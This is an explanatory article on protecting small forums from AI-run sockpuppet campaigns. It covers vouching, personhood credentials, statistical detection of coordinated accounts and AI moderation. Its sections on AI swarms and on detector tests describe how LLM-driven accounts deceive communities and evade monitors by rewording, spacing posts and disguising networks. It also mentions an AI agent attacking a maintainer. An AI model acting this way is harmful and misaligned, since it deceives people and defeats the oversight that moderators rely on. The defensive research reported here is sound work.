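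More than 3,000 people bookmarked Vouch on GitHub within two weeks, and developers of the website software Plone discussed adopting it in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. That interest doesn't show whether Vouch works. In his documentation from that month, Hashimoto calls the system experimental and gives no figures on how many bad contributions it stopped or how many good contributors gave up. To find out, a project would have to count bad contributions and the good contributors who give up, before and after adopting Vouch.

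Some projects have gone further and refuse all code from outsiders. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that Flue and tldraw do this partly because AI usually wrote the code, and that they have their own AI agents make the changes instead. A software project can work this way, but a forum can't, because its content comes from outside contributions.

In an invitation tree, ordinary members vouch for newcomers. Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, requires an invitation from an existing member and publishes who invited whom. If a moderator finds one false account, the tree shows who invited it and whom else that member invited. An operator who brings in 40 accounts through one gullible member can therefore lose all 40 at once. To avoid this, he has to fool many members separately.

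The invitation tree makes false accounts that invite each other easier to find, but it doesn't stop them. If every account may invite two people a year, one false account can become 27 in three years, all on the same branch. But a large branch isn't proof of an attack, because an honest early member may have indirectly introduced many honest people, as Yu and colleagues point out in *SybilLimit*. Moderators who cut off a whole branch because of a few bad accounts would ban many of those honest people too.

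The penalty for inviting an attacker also shouldn't be too harsh. If 2% of newcomers turn out to be hostile and the forum bans whoever invited them, a member who invites five people has about a 10% chance of being banned. Members would stop inviting anyone. Temporarily suspending a member's right to invite is enough to slow an operator down, and members can tolerate it. A reader of Kingsbury's post wrote that chains of referrals had worked well in private file-sharing communities, but he gave no figures.

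### Who gets shut out, and who gets in anyway

People tend to vouch for their friends, so a forum that relies on vouching can turn into a clique. Vouch partly avoids this by letting newcomers who don't know anyone approach the maintainers directly, but the maintainers may still prefer people like themselves. A forum can limit this bias by publishing what it expects from newcomers and letting several moderators decide.

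Vouching is hardest on people who have nobody to ask. Kingsbury objected that a web of trust would close forums like woof.group to some of the people who need them most, including those who are closeted, isolated or at risk from their government. Requiring members to meet in person makes this worse. Publishing an invitation tree can also expose someone who joined through a friend, but moderators could use the tree without publishing it.

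A forum can let newcomers with a sponsor join directly and hold other newcomers in an approval queue. An attacker will probably apply through the queue too, and may flood it, but sponsored newcomers can still join while that happens.

Vouching also fails if an attacker takes over an account that members already trust, either by stealing it or by buying it from a member who has lost interest. Chiang cites the Shai-Hulud worm, malicious software that spread through trusted developers' accounts. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that SybilGuard and SybilLimit are highly vulnerable when an attacker takes over well-connected accounts.

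SybilGuard suggests that members limit themselves to about 30 links, which restricts how much trust a thief can exploit by stealing an account. This helps in a large network, but on the example forum with 200 members, 30 links could let in 300 false accounts at ten per link. A small forum therefore needs a much lower cap, perhaps two invitations a year. It can also suspend an account's right to invite when the account becomes active again after a long silence. Neither rule stops the thief from posting under the stolen name, and members may believe the posts because they knew the previous owner.

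When projects share lists, one project's mistake can affect the others. A tool described by rosslazer in *Show HN* collects Vouch files from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. Its developer planned to let projects approve contributors automatically based on these scores. An operator who fooled one popular project could then get into many others. The operator could also create projects, use false accounts to bookmark them so they look popular, and then vouch for himself.

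Wrongful denunciations can spread the same way. If each of 50 projects wrongly denounces one contributor in 1,000, someone who contributes to ten of them has about a 1% chance of being wrongly denounced. If the projects import each other's lists, a single wrongful denunciation shuts that person out of all 50. As with a mistaken ban, this hurts an honest developer far more than an operator, who can change names. Vouch doesn't require projects to import denunciations. A project can instead treat one from elsewhere as a reason to look at the person's contributions before deciding.

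## Should members have to prove that they are people?

A forum can ask for proof that a person is behind each account, instead of judging what newcomers write or whom they know. The most common checks no longer prove much, because software can pass them or an operator can pay a few cents to get past them. Stronger checks require a person to show up somewhere. They would make an attack with hundreds of accounts much harder, but few people can pass them online yet, and some members have good reasons to refuse.

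### What each proof costs an attacker

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a line of distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI can now solve many of these puzzles, and that human workers will solve the rest for a fraction of a cent each. Even at a full cent each, getting 500 accounts past a CAPTCHA would cost $5. Harder puzzles don't help much, since they also stop more people. Privacy-minded people already see the most puzzles. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* quotes a complaint from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that private browsing brings "endless CAPTCHAs".

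Requiring a phone number raises costs for a campaign's operator, but one person can get many numbers. It also makes honest members easier to track from site to site.

Some sites ask for a photo of an identity document, often with a selfie. An operator can generate both images or buy photos of real people holding their passports. A live video call is only a little harder to fake. Kingsbury wrote on aphyr that his colleagues' companies had hired people who faked their interviews with language models and real-time video manipulation. Some passports contain a chip with digitally signed details. An operator can't forge that signature, so he would need genuine passports to pass a check that reads the chip.

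Biometric enrolment measures part of the body and compares it with the records of everyone already enrolled. World ID, for example, scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. A campaign operator then needs a different person for each identity, unless he can fool or tamper with the scanner. Requiring newcomers to meet a moderator has the same effect.

| Proof | What the operator needs for 100 accounts | What an honest member gives up |
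|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | $1 at most | A little time |
| Phone number | About $26 at the average US price, less if accounts can share numbers | A number that can link them across sites |
| Photo of an identity document | 100 sets of generated or bought images | Name, face and date of birth |
| Iris scan | 100 people | A scan of their eyes and a trip to a scanner |
| Meeting a moderator | 100 people | Travel time and being seen |

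### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing who that person is. In Adler and colleagues' proposal, each issuer gives a person only one credential, and nobody can link its use on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. The issuer could be a government, a company or a non-profit organisation. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID. However, the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

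Suppose Anna wants to join a woodworking forum that asks for a credential. She first enrols with an issuer, which checks that she is a person and hasn't enrolled before. It can check this using an identity document, a biometric scan or the word of people it already trusts. Her phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list. If she enrolled with a passport, the issuer can record that the passport has been used without recording which key is hers.

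When Anna signs up to the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on the issuer's list". The forum can check the proof but can't tell which key is hers.

Anna could still repeat the proof for a hundred accounts, so her phone also has to send a code:

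code = H(private key, name of the site)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and site always produce the same code, so the forum can recognise a second sign-up. The zero-knowledge proof also has to show that the phone calculated the code correctly, because otherwise Anna could make one up. On another forum she would have a different code, so the two administrators couldn't link her accounts by comparing their lists.

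The private key has to be long and random. If the code came from a passport number instead, a government could run every passport number through H and look for matches on the forum's list.

A forum can also allow each person several accounts. To allow three, it could have the phone include 1, 2 or 3 in the calculation, which gives three unrelated codes. Anna could then use a separate account for a sensitive subject, and not even the administrator would know it was hers.

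If the forum allows three accounts per person and bans Anna, it can block only the code for the account that broke the rules, so she can carry on with the other two. Lost phones are another difficulty, because an issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that a lost one soon stops working. But if the replacement has a new private key, it produces a new code, and a banned member can return.

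### What a credential doesn't prove

A credential doesn't prove that its holder wrote the posts, because Anna could let an agent run her account. It also doesn't prove that she means well. Kent, the troll on the feminist forum, would have passed a check that he was a person, and the operator of the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer presumably would have too.

Anna could also lend or sell her credential. If sites let people open unlimited accounts with one credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to software. They argue that limiting the number of accounts per credential would make credentials scarce and more expensive to buy, because a person with only one has more to lose by selling it.

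This argument is weaker for a small forum. Someone who has never heard of Anna's woodworking forum loses almost nothing by verifying one account there for a stranger, because they can still use their credential everywhere else.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Even if people lend their credentials, an operator can't create more accounts without recruiting more people. If he recruits r people, the forum accepts credentials from s issuers, and each credential allows k accounts, he can open at most:

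r × s × k

The Zurich team ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview. If the subreddit had allowed one account per credential and accepted a single issuer, the team would have needed 34 people. With three issuers, each person could have held three credentials, so the team would have needed only 12 people. A university team might find 12 volunteers, but each extra person makes the project harder to keep secret.

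A limit of one account per person matters more when moderators ban accounts quickly. In the approval-queue example, the operator needed up to 70 replacement accounts a day, or 490 a week, which cost him $147 at 30 cents each. Under the limit, each ban would use up someone's place on the forum, so he would need 490 different people. If each charged $5 to verify an account, he would pay $2,450 a week. The $5 is a guess, and some people might do it for much less, but he would still have to find 490 of them.

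A spammer who targets many forums can spread the cost of buying credentials across them. Suppose he pays 20 people $20 each to hand over their credentials completely. If he uses all 20 on each of 1,000 forums, he gets 20,000 accounts for $400, or two cents each. A forum that bans one of these accounts can't warn the others, because the same credential produces a different code on every site to protect the privacy of members like Anna. Credentials are therefore a better defence against someone with a grudge against one forum than against a spammer who will post anywhere.

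These credentials also suit votes, where moderators have no text to judge. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a vendor's price of two cents per Reddit upvote and estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post high enough for chatbots to quote it. If only votes backed by a credential counted, those 20 upvotes would need 20 people's credentials, assuming a single issuer and one account per person. A forum could require credentials only for voting, so members who didn't want one could still post.

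### What Reddit checks

In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that the rule applies only to accounts whose behaviour looks automated, and that Reddit may restrict those that fail the check. Huffman said such checks would be rare. According to Novaknown, Reddit was still checking only suspicious accounts in November.

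*Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) describes a separate plan to make Reddit mainly a site for logged-in users, starting with tests outside the United States. Software can also have an account, so a login doesn't prove that a visitor is a person.

For now, Reddit's checks use methods on the user's own device, such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a cryptographic key that people usually unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit admitting that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality". One person could therefore approve many accounts. If each approval took five seconds, 500 would take about 42 minutes.

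These checks would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. Its accounts posted too slowly to look automated. If Reddit had asked for proof anyway, a team member could have used a passkey. Reddit also lets each community decide whether human members may post AI-written text.

Huffman would like to use services such as World ID, which can distinguish one person from another. He regards government ID as a last resort for countries that require it, such as the UK and Australia. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes his promise that no system Reddit uses will reveal users' identities to Reddit, or their Reddit activity to the company that verifies them.

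The UK's age checks are less private than a personhood credential. According to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*, Reddit users send a selfie or a photo of an identity document to the company Persona. Persona keeps the image for up to seven days, and Reddit keeps the user's date of birth and verification status. An age check also doesn't have to limit how many accounts an adult can have.

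Attackers might be able to turn Reddit's checks against honest members. Reddit plans to treat reports, and even comments that call someone a bot, as possible signs of automation. A few sockpuppets that accuse a subreddit's regulars of being bots could do more damage if each accusation might also trigger a check. PPC Land reports that users fear hostile people will force verification on those they disagree with. One user said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot and hadn't restored her account even after she sent videos of herself. Huffman didn't explain in his post how Reddit would prevent such abuse.

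### What a small forum can use

World ID is the largest system of this kind. *Who Gets to Be Real Online?*, by malinking, reports that it has 18 million people in 160 countries and that companies including Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign use it. That is three times the 6 million sign-ups that Adler and colleagues cited for July 2024, but only about 0.2% of the world's population. If a forum's 200 active members were typical of the world, probably none of them would have a World ID. More members of a programmers' forum would probably have one, but making it compulsory would still exclude most of them.

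Other systems are smaller or less developed. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential, and Mozilla has proposed an anonymous credential system called PACT.

Meeting people is the strongest check that volunteers can run without help from a platform, but it takes a lot of time. Moderators who spend 15 minutes with each of 50 newcomers need 12.5 hours, which is about three months of moderation at the average subreddit's eight minutes a day.

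Meeting everyone at once is quicker than meeting them separately. Adler and colleagues mention "pseudonym parties", in-person events where people can get a credential without giving their names. If every event takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two and collect a second credential. This meets Douceur's condition that a system must test all identities at once.

A local club could do this without cryptography. A moderator could put single-use invitation codes in identical envelopes, shuffle them and let each person at the meeting take one. The forum would know that each code went to someone who was there, but not to whom. But if only two people come, the moderator can probably guess whose account is whose. Someone could also return for another code next month unless the moderator recognises them, and attendees could sell their codes, just as they could sell a digital credential.

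### Members who need to stay anonymous

Requiring members to meet in person would shut out many of the closeted, persecuted and isolated people Kingsbury worried about. A personhood credential would solve only some of their problems.

A closeted member may mainly fear that a family member or employer will find out about the account. A passport photo would be a serious risk if someone stole the forum's records. A personhood credential would leave only a code in those records, which reveals less than the email address or phone number that many forums already ask for. If a forum replaced phone checks with credentials, this member could be better off.

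But the member also has to believe the system is private, and few people can check the cryptography themselves. Adler and colleagues accept that fear of exposure alone can stop people from speaking freely. The credential also doesn't hide a member's network address or stop websites from tracking their browser. A dishonest site could even ask for a passport photo and falsely claim that it's needed to renew the credential.

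A persecuted member may not be able to get a credential. A hostile government could refuse to issue one or keep iris scanners out of the country. It could then dismiss dissidents' posts as the work of bots because the dissidents had no proof of personhood. Accepting foreign issuers would help some of these people, but each additional issuer may let an attacker open another account for every person he recruits.

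Isolated people may live too far from a scanner or a meeting. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite. One reader of Kingsbury's post, who lives in the woods, wrote that communities like woof.group can be a matter of life and death, especially for young and rural queer people.

Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, because sites that can't keep bots out might start demanding legal identity documents. Large platforms could plausibly do this, but volunteers who run a hobby forum are less likely to want to store passport photos and might close registration instead.

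A forum could make credentials optional and send people without them to an approval queue, but those people would suffer most of the delay during an attack. In the earlier lottery example, each of the 50 genuine newcomers had a 22% chance of getting a post in on any given day. If half of them had credentials and skipped the lottery, the other 25 would still have only a 23% chance.

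## Can coordination be detected when every message is different?

A moderator who can't tell whether one account is genuine may still notice that five accounts behave too much alike. Language models let an operator remove the most obvious similarities, such as repeated text, at almost no cost. In tests, software that compares the meaning of posts could still find a campaign that pushed its message several times a day, but it did poorly against a quieter one. A small forum has too few posts for most statistical methods to work, so its moderators depend more on knowing their members and sharing information with other communities.

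### How to find accounts that behave alike

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts search for similarities that independent users rarely have, such as identical text, the same obscure links, posts repeatedly made within seconds of each other, or nearly the same followers. One match is weak evidence, because thousands of strangers share a popular article, but thirty matches between the same two accounts are hard to explain by chance.

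Comparing accounts can reveal coordination that is missed when each account is judged separately. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes fox8, a network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts often linked to the same websites, promoted similar hashtags and interacted with one another. Botometer, a tool trained before ChatGPT came out, scores each account separately on more than 1,000 features. It rated the fox8 accounts as human-like.

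To turn matches into a list of suspects, researchers build a similarity network. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use a typical method. They choose what counts as a match, such as two accounts posting the same link within an hour, and count the matches for every pair of accounts. Busy accounts match more often by chance, so the count has to allow for how much both accounts post:

weight = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

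Here c is the number of matches between two accounts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts each account wrote. Suppose two regulars write 200 posts each and match 20 times, while two new accounts write ten posts each and match six times. The regulars have more matches, but their weight is 20/200, or 0.1, while the new accounts' weight is 6/10, or 0.6. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis left out this correction for post counts, large news channels looked more suspicious than the fake campaign the researchers had planted.

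An investigator can then link every pair of accounts whose weight is above a threshold. Accounts linked directly or through others form a cluster for a person to check. If the weight is 0.6 for Anna and Ben, 0.5 for Ben and Carl, and 0.2 for Anna and Carl, a threshold of 0.4 puts all three in one cluster. A single mistaken link can therefore place an innocent member in a group of sockpuppets.

### Sockpuppets and hate raids before language models

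Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, searched for sockpuppets in nine online communities, including the comment sections of CNN and the A.V. Club. Disqus, the company that ran the comments, gave them data on 2.9 million users, including disguised network addresses. The researchers first removed the most heavily used addresses, which might belong to a whole office or country. They then counted two accounts as sockpuppets of one person if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other.

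The study identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. The two accounts in a pair appeared together in about 20 times as many comment threads as two ordinary users did, and voted on each other's posts about 23 times as often, nearly always favourably. They also wrote more like each other than like anyone else. The operator typically opened the second account after writing only 18% of the first account's posts, so many sockpuppets were probably planned rather than created in reaction to losing an argument.

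Many of the sockpuppets seemed harmless. In 403 groups the accounts had almost the same display name, which suggests that their owners weren't hiding anything. When sockpuppets appeared in the same discussion, 30% supported their partner and 10% argued against it, perhaps to draw attention or to make the other side look foolish. Two accounts that argue in public may therefore still belong to the same person.

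The researchers trained a program to find sockpuppets without using network addresses. Given a sockpuppet and an ordinary account with similar activity, it rated the sockpuppet as more suspicious 68% of the time. When it was given one known sockpuppet and had to find its partner, the figure rose to 91%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the researchers having defined sockpuppets as accounts that post together. They would also have missed anyone who used a different network address for each account. Still, a good next step for a moderator who has caught one sockpuppet is to check who replies to it and votes for it.

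The hate raids on Twitch in 2021 were much cruder. Attackers flooded streamers' chats with racist and antisemitic abuse, mostly from automated accounts. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues collected 245 million chat messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September and found 60 raids on 57 channels. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bots, and one faced 222. In most raids, all the messages arrived within 16 seconds.

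The accounts were easy to recognise afterwards because nearly all had random strings of letters and numbers as names, and a quarter were at most two days old when they first attacked. The messages in a raid were nearly identical, but the researchers found the raids by searching for repeated text and would have missed raids with varied wording. Raided channels were more likely than others to carry Twitch's LGBTQIA+ label (13.5% against 2.4%), so attackers may have used the labels to choose targets.

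Recognising a raid after 16 seconds doesn't stop it, so streamers' most useful tools were quick and indiscriminate. One streamer set up a button that let only followers post, and only small pictures, for ten minutes, so nobody could type abuse. Han and colleagues think Twitch could have prevented many raids with ordinary precautions, such as making new accounts wait before posting.

Seven Black or LGBTQ+ streamers described worse attacks than any in the chat data. One said raiders were in their chat for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Another blocked 300,000 to 400,000 suspected bots at a time and received threats against their children, and an address associated with the streamer spread online. The chat data covered only channels with at least 100 viewers on average, so nobody knows how often raiders hit the small channels that make up most of Twitch.

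### The forecast of AI swarms

A language model could give each of those 32 bots a believable name, a history and its own way of talking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal Science in January, forecast what a well-organised operator might do with this. They define a malicious AI swarm by five features:

- Its agents keep the same identities over time and remember what they have done.
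- They pursue a common goal but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt immediately to how people and the platform respond.
- They need little human supervision.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older campaigns mostly repeated a script. A swarm of AI-run accounts could try many versions of a message, see which one people respond to, and have other accounts spread it. It could also stay in a community for months and slowly change what members think everyone else believes. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass people with abuse that looks spontaneous, until the targets withdraw from public life.

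Jonas Kunst and his coauthors present these harms as conditional. UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* quotes Kunst as saying, "We're not predicting outcomes". Their own article gives a reason for caution, since researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. The article attributes part of this to the limits of human operators. AI might remove those limits, but that is also a forecast.

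Most of the defences Schroeder and colleagues propose are for platforms and governments. Platforms would continuously look for unusual coordination, submit to public audits and test their detectors against simulated swarms. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. Platforms could also ask for stronger proof of identity while still letting people post anonymously, and stop paying for fake engagement. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would collect and publish evidence. They also propose defensive AI agents that post openly labelled replies, but only under strict democratic oversight, because a government could use such agents against its critics.

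They don't expect detectors to catch everything, since operators can train a swarm to imitate a genuine grassroots movement. The aim is to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover. They also suggest that people may move to smaller communities to escape swarms. That might limit the damage on large platforms, but it would give operators more reason to follow people to the smaller communities.

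### Which signals survive rewording?

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small campaign on an imitation of X. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. In one version the ten knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on tactics.

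Telling the agents who their teammates were helped them almost as much as also having them meet. It raised the share of their reposts that went to one another's posts from 82% to 96%, compared with 94% when they also held meetings. The researchers conclude that telling agents who is on their side can be enough to coordinate them. But they also say the instructions in this version included explicit directions to coordinate, so knowing their teammates may not alone explain the change.

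The campaign would have been easy to find. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the campaign agents' posts averaged 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Rewording a message doesn't hide it if every account still makes the same point. But the agents had no instructions to avoid detection, and all of them ran on the same model.

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to disguise their bots. They collected posts by 1,907 real users of six news subreddits and added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The bots copied real users' posting frequency and mix of posts and comments, and wrote about general news between pieces of disinformation.

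A detector that read only the accounts' text was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 85% to 96% on four of the five older sets of Twitter accounts it was tested on. About 66% of the accounts in the newer set were human, so a program that labeled every account human would have done almost as well. The best detector that also used the network of replies was right 89.9% of the time, which was no worse than its results on several of the older sets. The often-repeated finding that older detectors fail on AI bots is therefore true mainly of detectors that look at accounts in isolation.

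An operator can also disguise the network. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), giving simulated bots more realistic connections reduced the accuracy of network-based detectors to 61.9% in one test. Disguise was already a problem before language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces it to a 2017 study in which existing detectors did much worse on spam bots that imitated people. Newer detectors may regain some accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents one that beat 11 others on both the BotSim accounts and fox8, but an operator can adapt to it.

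Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the most direct test of varied wording. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and inserted fictional campaigns by 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts for the campaign. They then measured how often each detector rated a campaign channel as more suspicious than a real one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

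| What the detector compares | When it works | When the operator adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% if channels copy each other | 36–53% if each channel rewords the message |
| Time of posting | 95–97% if channels post within five minutes | 42–54% if they spread posts over six hours |
| Shared links | 100% if posts carry the same link | No use if they carry none |
| Similar words | 86–93% if reworded posts repeat an unusual name | 74–80% if the claims are vague |
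| Similar meaning | 100% at four campaign posts a day | 87–94% at one a day with vague claims |

To compare meaning, a program turns each post into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. It counts two posts as a match if their lists are close enough and the posts appeared within six hours of each other. The method worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

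The detector would be little help in practice against quiet campaigns, despite its scores of 87% and 94%. An investigator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels in the harder case, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32, so four-fifths of the flagged channels would be real.

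The detector's mistakes were also uneven across groups. In that quiet campaign, it flagged about 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups contained only a few channels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same news sources resemble one another, and a circle of friends on a forum who read the same newsletter could likewise look like sockpuppets.

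A loud campaign in this test made up four of every 14 posts by its accounts, and a quiet one made up one of every 11. The ordinary posts that hide a quiet campaign cost little to generate, about 48 cents at the rate worked out earlier for the 1,400 that ten accounts need over two weeks. But ten quiet accounts deliver only ten campaign posts a day instead of 40. To deliver 40, the operator needs 40 accounts, which cost $12 at 30 cents each instead of $3. Avoiding the detector this way adds much more to his costs on a forum where accounts are expensive.

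Comparing messages by meaning may become less useful as more members write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a fully simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. The detector did little better than guessing, because the simulated ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real ones. The simulation exaggerates the problem by having one model write for everybody, but ordinary posts would also become more alike on a forum where most members polish them with the same assistant.

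Some signals don't depend on words. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each Twitter account's history as a string of symbols, with one for a post, another for a reply and so on. They split the string into sessions wherever the account had paused for more than an hour, and measured how much each session differed from the one before.

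One of their measures uses file compression, which makes repetitive data smaller. If C is the compressed size of some data, the difference between sessions s₁ and s₂ is:

[C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

Suppose two sessions each compress to 40 bytes. If they follow the same pattern, they might compress to 44 bytes together, a difference of (44 − 40)/40, or 0.1. If they have little in common, they might take 76 bytes, which gives 0.9. Genuine users tended to change moderately from one session to the next. Some bots hardly changed and others changed abruptly, while accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

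On 32 government-linked and other political campaigns, this method had an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of campaign accounts that a method flags with the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, and a perfect score is 1. Matching the accounts' posting times scored 0.76, shared hashtags 0.56 and shared reposts 0.53. But on fox8, the new method scored 0.94, while posting times and shared reposts both scored 0.99. ChatGPT had varied the bots' text, but their operator hadn't varied their timing or what they reposted.

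The new method will probably work less well for moderators than it did in the test. The program had already learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign, and moderators can't provide those until they have caught some of its members. Half of the test accounts belonged to the campaign, but the share on a real forum would normally be far smaller. The method might be most useful for finding the rest of a group after moderators have confirmed a few members.

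Even a campaign that escapes detection may change few minds, like the Russian one that Schroeder and colleagues cite. This result is less reassuring for small communities. Most comments by unknown accounts go unnoticed on a large network, but somebody reads nearly everything on a forum with 200 active members.

### What a small forum can use

A small forum has so few discussions that members who aren't coordinating often post in the same ones. Suppose 200 active members each post in five of the week's 20 threads, chosen at random. Any two members have a 7% chance of sharing three or more threads. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so about 1,400 would do so by chance. On a site with 2,000 threads, the chance for any one pair would be less than one in ten million.

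The forum's own past is a better baseline than a threshold from a study of Telegram. Moderators could calculate the weights for a quiet month and again for the weeks since the trouble began. If no pair scored above 0.2 in the quiet month and five new accounts now score 0.6 with each other, those accounts deserve a closer look. An ordinary laptop can do the calculation. At 100 posts a day, comparing each post with those from the previous six hours takes about 35,000 comparisons for two weeks of posts.

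An independent forum can also compare network addresses, as Kumar and colleagues did. A shared address is a reason to look further, though the two accounts may belong to a married couple. Different addresses prove very little, because a careful operator uses a different one for each account.

Members may notice things that none of these programs measure. Kumar and colleagues quote an exchange in which one sockpuppet called another's blog possibly the best it had ever read, and the other thanked it. An ordinary user then told the author to stop talking to himself. Longtime members can tell that a complaint about a moderator revives a quarrel from 2019, or that four newcomers claiming to live in the same town all get a street name wrong. But members also accuse innocent people of being bots, as they do on r/AskHistorians, so they should report their suspicions to the moderators privately.

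Moderators can act before they know who runs the accounts. If five new accounts always take the same side, moderators can treat their complaint as coming from one person and leave their votes out of a poll about the rules. If the accounts turn out to belong to five friends, they will have lost some influence for a few weeks but kept their place in the community.

### Sharing warnings and blocklists

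Other communities can supply some of the data that a small one lacks. When the Mastodon administrators compared notes about mrfr, they learned something they could not have found with any statistical test on a seven-user server.

What communities share matters. On Twitch, volunteers compiled a blocklist of 1,319,890 accounts that they believed were malicious bots. Han and colleagues found 516 of these accounts among the raiders in their data, along with 1,067 that weren't on the list, so the list covered about a third of the raiders they found. The true share was probably lower, because they started their search from the list.

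A list of account names goes out of date quickly when accounts are disposable. Almost 65% of the raiding accounts appeared in only one channel, so blocking them elsewhere achieved nothing. The website that a spammer advertises is more useful to share, since he can't change it without giving up what he came to promote. A description of the attack, such as "new accounts that praise the forum for a week and then all complain about the same moderator", can also help, even after the names and wording change.

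Shared lists spread mistakes as well as warnings. Sery_Bot, a free tool that checks people in a Twitch chat against such lists, had more than 55,000 installations within two months of its release. Han and colleagues didn't measure how many names on the volunteers' list belonged to innocent people. If only one in 1,000 did, about 1,300 people could each be blocked in thousands of channels without knowing why or whom to ask. An operator can also try to get opponents listed. Schroeder and colleagues worry that a swarm could similarly mislead their AI shields with false reports.

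A list does less harm if every entry includes the evidence, the date and the community that reported it, and expires after a few months. A forum can hold a listed person's first posts for approval instead of refusing them. It can also wait to act until two communities have reported the same account. If each community wrongly lists one honest person in 1,000, and they judge separately, both will list only about one honest person in a million. The second report adds no protection if one community copied the other's list.

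Communities also need to be careful about what a warning reveals. A server for closeted people shouldn't give strangers its applicants' names or network addresses, even to check whether an applicant is a spammer. It can share the text a confirmed spam account wrote and the link it advertised without exposing anyone else.

Attackers may also monitor the places where moderators share warnings. During the hate raids, defenders joined the chat servers where raiders organised and reported them, until the raiders began screening newcomers. An operator could just as easily join a moderators' chat room and learn which of his accounts they had noticed. Moderators who share warnings should therefore know one another, and a small private group may work better than a public list.

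## Can AI moderators restore the balance?

If software can write a post for a fraction of a cent, it can also read one for about as little. A forum could have a language model check every post instead of volunteers. Models can already catch a lot of spam and plain insults, but they are much worse at applying a particular community's rules. They also save volunteers little time during an attack unless they can remove posts without a volunteer's approval, and then their mistakes silence real members.

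### How an AI moderator works

Older filters, such as Reddit's Automod, search for words and patterns that a moderator has listed. An AI moderator instead receives the community's rules in ordinary language, along with the post and usually the discussion around it, and returns a verdict and a reason. Human moderators can change a rule by editing its wording. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this approach "policy-as-prompt". One of their examples is gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and supply with a written policy.

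The forum's software then publishes the post, hides it or flags it for a person, who also handles appeals. A model can help that person too, by summarising a long quarrel or drafting an explanation for the post's author, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the model reads 3,000 tokens of rules, discussion and post, and writes a 100-token verdict. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, checking 1,000 posts costs about 35 cents, almost the same as it costs to generate them. A forum with 100 posts a day would pay about a dollar a month. Kath and colleagues note that large platforms often can't afford to run a large model on every post, so they use smaller, faster models first and the large one only for difficult cases. A small forum has few enough posts to skip this filtering.

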